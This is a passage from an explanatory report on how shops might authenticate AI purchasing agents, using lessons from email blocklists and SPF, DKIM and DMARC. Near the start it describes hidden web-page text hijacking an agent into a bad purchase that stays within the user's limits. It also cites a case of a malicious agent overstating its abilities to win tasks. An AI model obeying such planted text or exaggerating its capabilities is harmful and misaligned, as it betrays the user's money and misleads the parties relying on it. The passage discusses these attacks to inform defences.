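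| Cart mandate | The user's key approved this basket at this price | Whether the user read it, and whether the agent chose well |
| Intent mandate | The user's key approved these conditions in advance | Whether the user would have wanted this particular purchase |

### What none of these checks can show

An operator can replace the model behind its agent and keep the same key. The agent may then behave quite differently, though its signatures will still be valid. A verifiable credential could name the model, but the shop would still have to trust the operator to run that model.

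Xu and colleagues try to reduce this problem by having the other party test the agent when the two make contact, for instance on its current context and workload. On an Ethereum test network, their system responded within seconds and blockchain fees stayed below a dollar. They note that an agent can prove its identity and still exaggerate what it can do. They cite the security firm Trustwave SpiderLabs, which showed that a malicious agent could win most of the available tasks by overstating its abilities, without faking its identity.

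Hijacking is harder to detect. If Ana's delegation covers only running shoes up to $150, a shop that checks it will refuse the gift cards from the earlier example. But if hidden text on a web page steers the agent to a bad $149 pair, the order is within Ana's limits and the agent signs it with its real key. If she approved the limits in advance, no credential in the table would reveal the problem. A cart mandate would at least give her a chance to notice.

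In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) separate two records of each action. One traces authority from the user through the operator to the agent, and the other traces information, including the web pages and messages that led the agent to act. Because a hijacked agent still has a valid record of authority, they recommend checking both records each time an agent uses a tool, to establish whether the text that led to the action was authorised to direct it.

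A shop can't do the second half of that check alone because it doesn't see what the agent has read, so it has to rely on the operator to track this and stop the agent. Surapani and colleagues conclude that such enforcement while an agent is running is one of the main unsolved problems.

### The missing issuer

A credential is useful only if the shop trusts whoever signed it, and no issuer of agent credentials yet has the trust of most websites. Most of the proposals avoid this problem. Meunier and Major don't define how anyone earns trust, and the IETF's charter rules out assigning reputations to bots. Xu and colleagues assume that the issuer does its job correctly. Reid and colleagues say that controls on agents depend on infrastructure that is still missing, including agent identity standards.

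An agent's name is easier to verify than its conduct. Web Bot Auth can reuse the web's existing certificate authorities, which already let a shop confirm that it has reached agent.example. Login providers can similarly confirm who a user is. But neither can confirm that an agent is safe or honest.

Some companies already do part of this job. The payment networks vet agents for their own programmes, and Cloudflare verifies bots that apply through its dashboard. The companies' own customers take these decisions into account, but an operator that wants access everywhere has to satisfy each company separately.

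In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) describe a possible wider system in which independent issuers, called anchors, would each publish the test that an operator has to pass, such as being a registered company or paying $100. Websites would then choose which anchors to accept, much as they rely on a small number of certificate authorities now. Small websites couldn't realistically act as their own anchors, because operators wouldn't bother to register with them, but a large CDN could. In their view, the worst outcome is that websites keep asking agents for credentials from yet another anchor.

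A $100 fee would also make new identities much more expensive than phone-verified accounts. Agreeing on a few anchors would help honest operators. But it would also give those anchors a lot of power over who gets in, so it matters who decides which keys to trust.

### The privacy objection

An ID that lets a shop recognise an honest agent also lets a website single out an agent it dislikes. Rescorla and Barnes worry that websites could block agents that act in the public interest. A government site could block bots that track law enforcement, an employer or landlord those that look for discrimination, and a shop those that compare prices. People would also lose the ability to read the web anonymously with automated tools.

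Signing is voluntary, but an operator has no real choice if it wants access to a website that admits only signed agents. Meunier and Major accept that their protocol reduces anonymity and consider it the wrong choice for an agent that doesn't want to identify itself. They also argue that the lack of a signature gives a website no reason to treat a visitor differently, though a website can still do so.

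Another reply is that an ID needn't identify a person. Meunier and Major advise operators to use keys that represent a company or a role, because a key tied to one person would let websites track that person. This works well for users of large services, since a signature from Meta's agent could come from any of millions of people, but it works badly for somebody who runs an open-source agent from their own domain, because any shop that sees the domain can link the visits. Changing keys doesn't help, since the domain stays the same.

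The draft *HTTP Signature-Key Header* (Hardt and Meunier, 2026) lets an agent send a pseudonymous key with its request. A shop could recognise the same key next time without learning who owns it. But the agent could switch to a new key whenever it liked, which brings back the problem of identities that are easy to create.

Rescorla and Barnes propose a more ambitious solution. An agent first registers with an anchor, which checks the agent and gives it a signed endorsement. On its first visit to a website, the agent proves that it holds a valid endorsement without revealing anything else, using a mathematical method called a zero-knowledge proof. The website then issues the agent an anonymous credential with a usage limit.

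To prevent the agent from collecting many credentials, the proof includes a code that depends on the endorsement, the website and the current time window. If the agent tries to register twice in the same window, the website sees the same code and detects the repeat. The code differs between websites, so they can't use it to link their visitors. Each website learns which anchor approved the agent, but not which agent it is. The website also can't use the credential to link one request to the next, although IP addresses and other technical traces may still identify the agent.

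The anonymous credential has no record attached, unlike the signed pseudonyms that Friedman and Resnick suggested. A website can therefore limit how much each agent does, but it can't keep a list of good or bad agents or audit what any of them did. If an anonymous agent places fraudulent orders, the website can complain to the anchor or refuse every agent that the anchor has approved.

The IETF working group has taken the proposal seriously, allotting 40 minutes each to anonymous credentials and signed identities on the agenda for its July meeting (IETF, 2026). But Rescorla and Barnes warn that their design has not yet had significant security analysis.

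Shops could reasonably accept anonymous agents for browsing and require identified ones for purchases. Somebody who buys shoes usually gives the shop a name, a delivery address and a means of payment, so hiding the agent's identity protects little, and the shop needs to know whom to refuse next time. An agent that only reads pages can do less harm, mostly by sending too many requests, and a usage limit deals with that. However, a shop that doesn't want its prices compared has no commercial reason to accept anonymous agents.

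## Email blocklists and the senders they wrongly blocked

Since the 1990s, mail server operators have had to decide which unfamiliar computers to accept mail from, because anybody can send mail to anybody and many of those computers send spam. In 1997, the engineers Dave Rand and Paul Vixie started a list of IP addresses that had sent them spam. As Levine explains in *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (2010), other network managers wanted to use it, so Rand and Vixie published it through DNS, the system that computers use to look up internet names. Such lists are usually called DNS blocklists. More than 700 public ones were running by 2012, according to Lewis and Sergeant's *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (2012).

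### One lookup

Suppose a computer at the address 192.0.2.99 connects to a mail server to deliver a message. The server reverses the four numbers, adds the name of the blocklist, and looks up the result as if it were a website:

```
Look up:  99.2.0.192.bad.example.com
Answer:   127.0.0.2
Reason:   "Dynamic address"
```

If the sender is on the list, DNS returns a code in the form of an IP address. If not, it replies that the name doesn't exist. A separate record can also give the reason for the listing, which the receiving server often copies into the error message that the sender gets back.

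Reversing the IP address is useful because DNS names run from the specific to the general. A list operator can use a single entry, `*.2.0.192.bad.example.com`, to cover all 256 addresses that start with 192.0.2.

Mail servers typically check the sender's IP address against several lists in turn and reject the connection at the first match. If the address is on none of them, as is usual for legitimate mail, the server accepts the connection. Other servers treat a match as one factor in a spam score. Servers also store lookup results for as long as the list allows, from minutes to days, so a sender can stay blocked after the list has removed it.

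### Getting on a list and getting off

Many blocklist operators catch spammers with spam traps, which are email addresses that no real person uses. Spammers collect these addresses when they scan web pages. As Sinha, Bailey and Jahanian explain in *Shades of Grey*, the operator then lists any sender that has written to more than a set number of traps. A complaint from a recipient can also lead an operator to test the sender's server for weaknesses. One common weakness was an open relay, a mail server that forwards messages for anyone.

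A blocklist may include every address that an internet provider assigns temporarily to home customers, whether or not the address has been misused. Those customers normally send mail through the provider's own server, so mail that comes directly from such an address is often sent by malware.

A sender can get off a blocklist by waiting or by asking. Lewis and Sergeant recommend that listings expire unless the reason for them persists. For lists that detect spam quickly, they also favour "no questions asked" removal, in which the operator removes any address on request. This corrects mistakes fast and avoids arguments, and an address that starts sending spam again is soon relisted.

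Under the guidelines, a list operator should answer a removal request within two days and must answer within seven. It must not charge for removal, a practice Lewis and Sergeant compare to a protection racket. It also must not use its own list to filter removal requests, since that would block the people who most need to write. But the guidelines are voluntary, and a sender on a list whose operator ignores them has to persuade the operator of each mail server separately to accept its mail.

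### How often the lists were wrong

In June 2008, Sinha and colleagues tested four blocklists on an academic network of more than 7,000 computers. Over about ten days, they observed just over a million delivered messages, roughly 80% of them spam. They used the spam filter SpamAssassin to decide which messages were legitimate. On four hand-sorted mailboxes, the filter mislabelled at most 0.6% of the legitimate mail and 4% to 6% of the spam.

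| Blocklist | Legitimate messages from listed addresses | Legitimate senders' addresses on the list | Spam messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NJABL | 0.2% | 0.5% | 98.4% |
| SORBS | 9.5% | 26.9% | 64.8% |
| SpamCop | 2.3% | 13.6% | 34.9% |
| Spamhaus | 0.6% | 5.2% | 36.3% |

The lists' error rates are much higher when counted by sender than by message. Spamhaus listed the source of about 1 in 170 legitimate messages, but about 1 in 19 of the addresses that sent legitimate mail. Ten computers sent 80% of the legitimate mail, so a list could wrongly block many small senders without much raising its error rate by message. SORBS also blocked large senders, including six Gmail servers.

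Combining lists doesn't easily solve the problem. The overlaps that Sinha and colleagues report imply that a server rejecting anything on SORBS, SpamCop or Spamhaus would have missed 21% of the spam but refused about 11% of the legitimate mail. Requiring two of the three lists to agree would have missed 36% of the spam and refused about 1% of the legitimate mail, which is slightly worse than using Spamhaus alone.

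Most of the sources that were on no blocklist sent very few messages and soon stopped. Of 67,442 such sources outside the network, only about 100 sent 20 or more messages. One would expect this pattern when new identities are easy to obtain.

These figures come from one network 18 years ago, and they are sensitive to the definition of spam. When the researchers raised the minimum SpamAssassin score for spam from 5.0 to 5.5, some borderline messages counted as legitimate instead, and Spamhaus's error rate rose from 0.6% to 4.0%. The ranking of the lists is therefore more reliable than the exact rates.

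### Punished for a neighbour's spam

A blocklist entry identifies an IP address, but several people may share that address. Homes, offices and mobile networks often put many users behind one public address through network address translation (NAT). Providers also reassign addresses, so a new customer can inherit one that a spammer has just given up.

*Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) looked for both problems in 151 public blocklists covering spam and other kinds of attack. The lists, collected for 83 days in 2019 and 2020, contained 2.2 million addresses.

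To find shared addresses, the researchers used BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Their software contacted every BitTorrent program that seemed to be running at an address. If at least two different programs replied at the same time, several users were probably sharing the address. To find reassigned addresses, the researchers used records from small measuring devices that volunteers keep at home. If a device's address changed about once a day, they counted its whole block of 256 addresses as reassigned.

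Researchers found 29,700 shared and 22,700 reassigned addresses on the lists. About 60% of the lists included at least one shared address, and 53% at least one reassigned address. Together, these made up only about 2% of all listed addresses. The true share is probably much higher, because the method misses shared addresses with fewer than two active BitTorrent users and reassigned addresses in any address block without a measuring device.

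Ramanathan and colleagues conclude that a listing could affect as many as 78 users for as long as 44 days, but both numbers are extremes. They detected only two users on 68.5% of the shared addresses. Reassigned addresses stayed on a list for an average of three days and shared ones for ten, while 44 days was the length of the longer measurement period. They didn't observe whether any user's traffic was blocked.

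In a survey of 65 network operators, 59% said they used blocklists to block traffic directly. Of the 34 who answered questions about address reuse, 76% thought that reassigned addresses made the lists inaccurate, and 56% thought the same of addresses that providers share among many customers.

Reassigning addresses also helps spammers. In data that Padmanabhan examined, customers of the provider Orange got a new address after even the shortest outage. A spammer there could escape a blocklist by restarting their router, leaving the blocklisted address to the next customer.

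The damage can also spread from email to the web. Ramanathan and colleagues describe a person who got CAPTCHAs on every website that used Cloudflare because somebody else behind the same IP address was running a spam campaign. Cloudflare advised people in this position to get a new IP address, which may be expensive or impossible.

More recent data suggest that blocking one busy address could affect many people. In *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services*, Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues analysed a sample of Cloudflare's traffic from one day in February 2025, covering about 196 million addresses. The busiest 5% of addresses sent 55% of the requests. The researchers removed bots from the data, so the figure describes people rather than agents.

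### Why some lists block more than the spammer

If a few addresses in a range send spam, a list operator may deliberately list the whole range. Lewis and Sergeant defend this practice because spam from a few addresses can be good evidence about the rest of the range, including addresses that haven't sent any yet. Every filter makes mistakes, and some mail administrators are willing to lose some legitimate mail in return for less spam. Lewis and Sergeant therefore see nothing wrong with "collateral damage", provided the list operator discloses how aggressive its listings are.

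A wider listing can also put pressure on an internet provider. A provider that hosts a spammer collects fees while other people deal with the spam. If a blocklist names the provider's other customers as well, they will complain or leave, and keeping the spammer becomes expensive. This may well work, but it harms customers who have done nothing wrong.

List operators also argue that they only publish an opinion. Lewis and Sergeant write that a list without users doesn't block anything, so the administrator who chooses a list is responsible for the results. This is a reasonable answer to the administrator, who can switch to a milder list, but a poor one to an innocent sender, who didn't choose the list and would have to persuade each site using it to ignore it. Tens of thousands of sites may use a popular list.

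### e360 v. Spamhaus

e360 Insight, an Illinois email marketing company run by David Linhardt, challenged its blocklisting in court. Spamhaus, a British non-profit, had added the company to its register of known spam operations in December 2003. The register was meant for senders that at least three internet providers had dropped for breaking their rules, and e360 maintained that no provider had ever dropped it for that reason. It also alleged that Spamhaus listed companies that did business with known spammers and refused to remove them until they cut ties.

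e360 sued in 2006. Spamhaus at first contested the case, then withdrew its defence, and its lawyer told the court that it wanted to do "absolutely nothing". The court ruled for e360 by default and awarded it $11,715,000. It also ordered Spamhaus to stop listing the company unless there was clear evidence that e360 had broken US law.

When Spamhaus didn't comply, e360 asked the court to suspend Spamhaus's domain name, which would have disrupted the blocklist for everyone. In *e360 Insight vs. The Spamhaus Project*, Judge Kocoras (2006) refused, partly because the suspension would also have cut off all of Spamhaus's lawful activity on that domain.

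By then, Spamhaus had appealed the default judgment. *E360 INSIGHT v. the Spamhaus Project* (Ripple, 2007) let the judgment stand but set aside the damages award and the injunction. The appeals court had to treat e360's claims as true because Spamhaus had given up its defence, so the courts never tested whether e360 was a spammer. But the appeals court found no basis for making Spamhaus replace its listing criteria with US law, or for protecting e360 from a new listing based on new evidence.

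Kocoras awarded e360 $27,002, though the company's own estimates of its losses ranged from $11.7 million to $135 million. In 2011, when e360 no longer existed, the appeals court cut the award to three dollars because the company had shown lost revenue but not lost profit.

The case didn't settle how much power a list operator may have. *Judge Kocoras Cuts Down $11MM Award Against Spamhaus to $27,000*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that Spamhaus had a viable defence under Section 230, a US law that protects filtering decisions, but lost it through procedural problems. The case does show why a blocked sender will struggle to prove its losses. Hamilton (2011) points out in *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project* that Spamhaus didn't block any email itself. It gave its list away without recording who used it, so its staff were unlikely to know how many of e360's messages hadn't been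 delivered.

### The closed list that blocked everyone

The Open Relay Database (ORDB) was a blocklist of mail servers that forwarded messages for anyone. It closed on December 18, 2006, and posted a notice on its website asking administrators to stop using it. Many didn't, and their servers kept querying the list. When the servers got no answer, they accepted the mail, which is called failing open, so the administrators had no reason to notice that the list was gone.

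On March 25, 2008, ORDB began answering every query with 127.0.0.2, the code for "listed". *ORDB.org blocklisting all IP addresses* (Siles, 2008) reports that mail servers still relying on ORDB immediately started to reject all incoming mail. A day later, Aarnio, a postmaster for the Linux kernel's mailing lists, reported in *emails in jeopardy* (2008) that about a dozen recipient domains were bouncing messages as a result. The error messages led senders to think that ORDB had listed them in particular.

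ORDB wasn't the only closed list to do this. *Help, we're listed on ORDB!* (2008) explains that operators do it to get rid of traffic from sites that keep querying their lists. A similar failure can happen by accident. Levine describes an abandoned blocklist whose domain name was registered by someone else, who pointed every name under it to a web server. Many mail servers treat any answer as "listed", so the effect was much the same.

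Failing open doesn't help here, because the check succeeds and returns a wrong answer. Mail servers can guard against this with two test queries. A working list must include 127.0.0.2 and must not include 127.0.0.1. If the first is missing, the list has probably shut down, and if the second is present, the list is probably blocking everyone. Lewis and Sergeant also tell list operators to give at least a month's warning before closing, never to list the whole internet, and to keep the domain registered indefinitely.

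Shops that rely on a registry of agents could use the same kind of test, with one invented agent that the registry always lists and another that it never lists. Failures in an allowlist have the opposite effects from those in a blocklist. The registry would shut out every agent if it were empty and admit every fraudster if it matched every query.

### What carries over to agents

Agents on rented cloud servers have the same problem as people behind a shared address. A cloud company may route several customers through one address, and it gives old addresses to new customers, so a shop that blocks an address after a fraud may refuse another operator's honest agent the next day. Blocking all of a cloud company's addresses used to lose a shop hardly any customers, because few people shop from a data centre, but now it may lose the shop every customer whose agent runs there.

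The error rates above describe mail servers and home connections, so they should not be applied to agents. But the difference between error rates measured by message and by sender probably carries over. If a few large operators such as Meta and OpenAI send most of the agent traffic, a shop that counts only requests could wrongly refuse half of all small operators and still record a low rate of false exclusion. It should count operators as well.

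The biggest difference from early email is that an agent can sign its requests. Blocklists named IP addresses because early mail servers had few other ways to identify senders, although email has since gained sender authentication. A shop that checks signatures can refuse one operator's domain without blocking others on the same cloud, but agents that don't sign their requests can still be blocked along with their neighbours.

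Spam traps, which are email addresses that no honest sender has a reason to have, don't transfer well to transactions by AI agents. A message to a trap is almost certainly spam, but a fraudulent order for running shoes looks much like an honest one.

This also makes it riskier to take an agent off a blocklist quickly. An email blocklist operator can delist a spammer on request because spam traps will soon catch the spammer again, and a few extra spam messages do little harm. A shop may not learn about a stolen card for weeks, and each fraud costs it $200 in the earlier example. The shop therefore has good reason to investigate before it readmits an agent, so honest agents stay blocked for longer.

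Honest operators of AI agents may also find it harder than email senders do to learn why they were refused. A mail server usually returns an error message, which often gives the blocklist's reason. A shop may only show the agent a CAPTCHA, so the operator can't tell whether a list caused the refusal or whom to ask for removal.

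## Email sender authentication: SPF, DKIM and DMARC

Email blocklists had to rely on IP addresses because anyone could write anything on a message's From line. Engineers later developed three checks that connect a message to a domain name. The IETF publishes them in numbered documents called RFCs: Sender Policy Framework (SPF) in RFC 7208 (2014), DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) in RFC 6376 (2011), and Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) in RFC 9989 (2026). *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) reports that DMARC moved onto the IETF's standards track on May 20, 2026, when RFC 9989 was published.

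### One message, three checks

A hypothetical bank, bank.example, emails Ana an alert. The message has two sender addresses. Mail servers return undeliverable mail to the envelope address, and Ana sees only the From address.

```
Sending server:    192.0.2.10
Envelope sender:   bounces@news.bank.example
DKIM signature:    d=bank.example; s=key1
From:              alerts@bank.example
```

The bank has also published three records in DNS:

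```
news.bank.example
    v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 -all
key1._domainkey.bank.example
    v=DKIM1; p=MIGf...
_dmarc.bank.example
    v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@bank.example
```

For SPF, Ana's mail server looks up the record for the envelope domain, news.bank.example. This record is the bank's allowlist of its own servers, and `-all` means that no other server may send for that domain. The sending server is on the list, so SPF passes.

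For DKIM, the bank's server has signed the message with a private key. Ana's server uses the domain and key name in the signature to find the public key in DNS, then checks that the signature matches the message.

*Forward Pass* (2023) points out that neither SPF nor DKIM verifies the From address that Ana sees. A fraudster who owns fraud.example can list their server in its SPF record, sign with their own DKIM key, and still put alerts@bank.example on the From line.

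DMARC closes this gap by having Ana's server check that the From domain matches at least one domain that passed SPF or DKIM. By default, subdomains of the same organisation count as a match, so news.bank.example matches bank.example. The bank could require an exact match instead, but *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) reports that nearly all domain owners have found the looser rule sufficient.

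| Check | The bank's message | The fraudster's message |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | Pass, for news.bank.example | Pass, for fraud.example |
| DKIM | Pass, for bank.example | Pass, for fraud.example |
| DMARC | Pass, because both match the From domain | Fail, because neither matches it |

The `p` value in the bank's DMARC record shows how the bank wants mail servers to treat messages that fail. "Reject" means the bank considers them invalid, "quarantine" means it considers them suspicious, and "none" means it expresses no preference. Mail servers usually put quarantined messages in the spam folder. The `rua` address receives regular reports on mail that uses the bank's name. Herr and Levine recommend starting with "none" and reading the reports, because an organisation can overlook one of its servers or an outside company that sends mail for it.

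Sometimes a DNS lookup fails and Ana's server can't finish the check. The message then neither passes nor fails, and the server's operator decides what to do with it. Besides failing open or failing closed, the server can return a temporary error, and the sending server will try again later. Shops could do the same with agents, at least for purchases that can wait a few minutes.

### What forwarding broke

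Many people have an old address, perhaps from a university, that forwards mail to their current mailbox. The forwarding server isn't on the bank's SPF list, so SPF fails when the message reaches the current mailbox. DKIM usually survives because simple forwarding leaves the message unchanged. Herr and Levine therefore require domains that publish "reject" to sign their mail with DKIM and not rely on SPF alone.

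Mailing lists often add a footer or a subject tag to messages, which invalidates the author's DKIM signature. SPF can't help, because the message now comes from the list's server. A legitimate message therefore looks like a forgery, and if the author's domain has published a DMARC policy of "reject", subscribers' mail servers may refuse it. The list software can then mistake these refusals for signs of dead addresses and unsubscribe those subscribers.

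Large consumer mail providers began publishing "reject" about ten years ago, so mailing lists now have to change the From line, for example from bob@example.com to bob=example.com@user.somelist.example. The message passes DMARC because the From address uses the list's domain, but readers no longer see the author's real address.

The 2026 standard includes rules meant to limit the damage. Domains whose users might post to mailing lists should not publish "reject", and receiving servers must not refuse a message solely because its domain has done so. Without other evidence, they must treat the policy as "quarantine". But Herr and Levine write that few mail receivers take such precautions, and they doubt that any advice in the document will change that.

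The IETF had already tried a technical fix, the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), published as an experiment in RFC 8617 (2019). Before a mailing list changes a message, the list's server checks SPF, DKIM and DMARC, records the results and signs that record. Any later server can add its own signed record. These records show the final server whether the message passed before the list changed it.

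But a fraudster can also run a server and sign a false record that a forged message from the bank passed every check, so the receiver must know which intermediaries to trust. *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) reports that even early adopters didn't build proper reputation systems for intermediaries. They used allowlists of familiar ones, which worked between a few partners but not across the internet, which has far too many forwarders to list. ARC also didn't show what an intermediary had changed.

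Adams and Levine conclude that "Signatures Are Not Trust" and propose retiring ARC. According to Suped's *ARC is being retired* (2026), ARC was still an experimental protocol as of November 22, 2026, and the working group's chair had proposed waiting for DKIM2, a planned successor to DKIM. DKIM2 would sign each message's source and destination.

When one agent hands part of a purchase to another agent or to a remote browser, shops will similarly have to decide which intermediaries to trust.

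### From optional to compulsory

For years, these checks were optional, and many domain owners didn't use them. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF records at 60.2% of the top million domains and at 56.5% of a set of 12 million. Skipping them is understandable, since an owner who makes a mistake may lose legitimate mail, while much of the benefit goes to the people who would otherwise receive forgeries.

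A mandate can raise DMARC adoption quickly. In 2017, the US government ordered its civilian agencies to adopt DMARC. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that about 14% of the agencies' domains had DMARC when the order came out, and over 91% had it within 18 months.

Private companies then set similar requirements for other senders. Since February 2024, Google has required everyone who sends email to personal Gmail accounts to use SPF or DKIM. Bulk senders, who send about 5,000 or more messages a day, need both, plus a DMARC record and a From address that matches at least one of the authenticated domains. Google's *Email sender guidelines* allow the DMARC policy to be "none". Yahoo's *Sender Requirements & Recommendations* set nearly the same conditions from the same month.

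Google adds together the mail from a domain's subdomains, so a bulk sender can't avoid the stricter rules by splitting its mail among them. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* also says that a domain that reaches the threshold once remains a bulk sender permanently.

Google introduced the penalties gradually. It first returned temporary errors for a small portion of non-compliant messages, then began rejecting some in April 2024, as HKCERT's *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection* reported. It stepped up enforcement again in November 2025.

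*Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (Puneeth, 2025) announced Microsoft's rules for Outlook.com, Hotmail and Live addresses on April 2, 2025. Domains that send 5,000 or more messages to these services must pass both SPF and DKIM and have a matching DMARC record, which can again be set to "none". Microsoft began rejecting messages that break the rules on May 5, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft cracks down on bulk email with strict new Outlook rules* (2025). Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails* explains that Microsoft chose not to send these messages to the junk folder because senders and recipients would wonder why the messages were there.

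Google credits its rules with a 65% drop in unauthenticated messages received by Gmail users, 265 billion fewer such messages sent in 2024, and a 50% increase in bulk senders following good security practices, according to *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* by Valimail, which sells DMARC services. An earlier Gmail requirement for some form of authentication had already cut unauthenticated messages by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. None of these figures measures spam, and the number of unauthenticated messages also falls when spammers start signing theirs.

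DMARC records have become much more common too. EasyDMARC (2026), another vendor, found valid records on 29.1% of the top 1.8 million domains in 2023, 47.7% in 2025 and 52.1% in early 2026. Many of these domains set their policy to "none", which doesn't enforce DMARC. Two other 2026 scans show the same gap between publishing a record and enforcing it. Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* covers the most popular domains, and DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* covers a much broader sample.

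| 2026 scan | Domains | Publish DMARC | Publish without enforcing | Enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chenard | 99,300 | 58.1% | 20.9% | 37.2% |
| EasyDMARC | 1.8 million | 52.1% | 29.2% | 22.9% |
| DMARCguard | 5.5 million | 30.4% | 17.6% | 12.8% |

Since a policy of "none" satisfies all three mailbox providers, many owners probably published a record to get their mail delivered and did nothing more. Chenard found that 20.7% of domains with DMARC hadn't given an address for reports, so their owners can't use the "none" stage to find mistakes.

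Raw counts of DMARC records are less useful because a single company can create a huge number of them at once. *DMARC policy growth 2020 through 2025* describes surges of up to millions of records, many of which later vanished.

Adoption looks much higher by message than by domain, because large senders account for much of the mail. TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that only 5.26% of the messages Cloudflare scanned in the third quarter of 2026 came from domains without a DMARC policy, and that 89% of messages passed DMARC. But the pass rate depends heavily on the sample. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare tracked 230 billion daily threats and here is what it found* reports another Cloudflare analysis, of 450 million emails, in which 46% failed.

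### Phishing that passes every check

DMARC prevents a fraudster from using bank.example, but not from registering bank-alerts.example and setting up SPF, DKIM and DMARC for it. It also doesn't prevent the fraudster from using "Your Bank" as the display name, which many readers notice before the address. Herr and Levine write that a pass carries no "value assertion" about the message or the domain's owner. A pass shows only that the owner authorised the use of the domain.

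The security company Darktrace analysed 17.8 million phishing emails and found that 62% passed DMARC, as reported in Security Magazine's *62% of phishing emails can bypass DMARC verification checks* (2024).

An earlier comparison includes legitimate mail as well. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) gives these pass rates for January 2020:

| Type of email | Passed DMARC | Passed both SPF and DKIM | Passed at least one of SPF and DKIM |
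|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 30.0% | 10.0% | 39.6% |
| Phishing | 10.4% | 10.1% | 23.3% |

Phishing emails passed both SPF and DKIM just as often as clean emails did, so passing both was no evidence of honesty. Passing DMARC was some evidence, because clean emails passed it about three times as often as phishing emails did.

A pass is probably weaker evidence that mail is legitimate than it used to be. If 89% of ordinary mail and 62% of phishing pass DMARC, a pass is only about 1.4 times as common in ordinary mail. But a failure has become stronger evidence of phishing. In 2020, it was about 1.3 times as common in phishing as in clean mail, and with the newer figures it is about 3.5 times as common. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different companies, years and samples, but one would expect this pattern when nearly all honest senders and many dishonest ones adopt a check.

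The same may happen with Web Bot Auth. Once nearly all honest operators sign their agents' requests, shops will have good reason to distrust unsigned ones.

Mailbox providers therefore still rely on reputation. Google tells senders to keep the share of messages reported as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%, even if they authenticate their mail. Yahoo keeps a reputation for each IP address and each domain that signs with DKIM. Google also tells new senders to start with a low volume and increase it slowly, which resembles the dues for newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model.

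Authentication makes reputation fairer and more accurate. A good sender can keep its domain's record when it moves to a new server, and a forger can't damage that record, provided receivers ignore messages that fail DMARC when they assess the domain. Reputation based on IP addresses has neither advantage. But authentication can't give a good record to a domain that has just started sending.

### The trouble with running a small mail server

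People who run their own mail servers often complain that large providers refuse or hide their messages even when the senders follow the rules. The providers can reply that the rules are easy to follow. Someone who sends a few dozen messages a day to Gmail needs SPF or DKIM, an encrypted connection, correctly formatted messages, few spam complaints, and matching DNS records for the server's name and IP address. SPF takes one DNS record, and software can generate a DKIM key for free.

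Google allows for some of DMARC's problems. It doesn't require forwarded or mailing-list messages to have a matching From domain, and it tells bulk senders in its error messages which requirement they failed. Mailgun, which sells email services, found that 36.9% of the senders it surveyed weren't familiar with the 2024 requirements, and notes that many low-volume senders had little to change.

Some of the rules are harder for small senders to meet. The internet provider usually controls the record that links an IP address back to a name, so a person with a server at home may be unable to set it. If Google applied its 0.3% complaint limit literally, one complaint among 300 messages would also put a sender over it.

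Staying under the 5,000-message threshold also gives senders limited protection. Office Watch's *Stricter requirements for mass mailings to Microsoft mailboxes* advises anyone with their own domain, even a family, to meet the bulk rules, because many mail systems use the same checks to detect spam.

Meeting the rules doesn't guarantee delivery either. A small sender may share an IP address with other customers of an email service, whose behaviour affects the address's reputation. If they use up the address's Gmail quota, every domain that sends from it has to stop. Google offers an escalation process to bulk senders who meet all its requirements, but its FAQ describes no equivalent for small senders.

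The evidence that small servers suffer unfairly is mostly anecdotal, and individual cases are hard to interpret. Microsoft has acknowledged a problem that may temporarily cause it to reject more mail from certain IP addresses, but it did not say how many senders are affected. A commenter on Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, who had used a forwarded personal address for more than 20 years, reported never receiving a message needed to open some event tickets. The commenter was sure that Outlook.com had bounced it, but could only presume the reason.

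In a clearer case on Microsoft's help site, Outlook.com rejected mail from a domain that passed SPF and DMARC but failed DKIM. Outlook.com correctly applied its rule that high-volume senders must pass all three, though DMARC itself requires only that either SPF or DKIM pass and match the domain in the From address.

Microsoft seems to expect stricter enforcement to block some legitimate senders. It said the new rules don't cover business accounts because companies have complex mail flows that can break DMARC. It also accepts a DMARC policy of "none" for now because it wants to move towards stricter authentication without "major email disruptions".

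The authentication rules seem reasonable, since most honest senders can meet them with little effort. Reputation is a greater obstacle for small senders, because it depends on a sending history that a new or tiny server doesn't have. People who run open-source agents at home could face the same difficulty. They could easily publish a key and sign requests, but a shop that also required a long record of successful purchases would exclude almost all of them.

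## Who writes the lists of trusted agents

A shop that doesn't have time to judge thousands of operators can use someone else's list. Network and payment companies began offering lists of AI agents in 2025, and some publishers now keep strict lists for their own sites. An agent on one list isn't guaranteed a place on another, because the list-makers use different criteria.

| List | Who decides | What earns a place | What a place gives |
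|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's verified bots | Cloudflare | Honest identification and good behaviour | Recognition at websites that use Cloudflare |
| Visa's and Mastercard's agent programmes | The card network | Meeting the programme's rules | Recognition by merchants and a way to pay |
| Visa's Agentic Directory | Visa | Being a legitimate merchant | Sales to agents that use Visa's infrastructure |
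| A publisher's allowlist | The publisher | Being useful to the publisher | Permission to read the site |

### Cloudflare's directory

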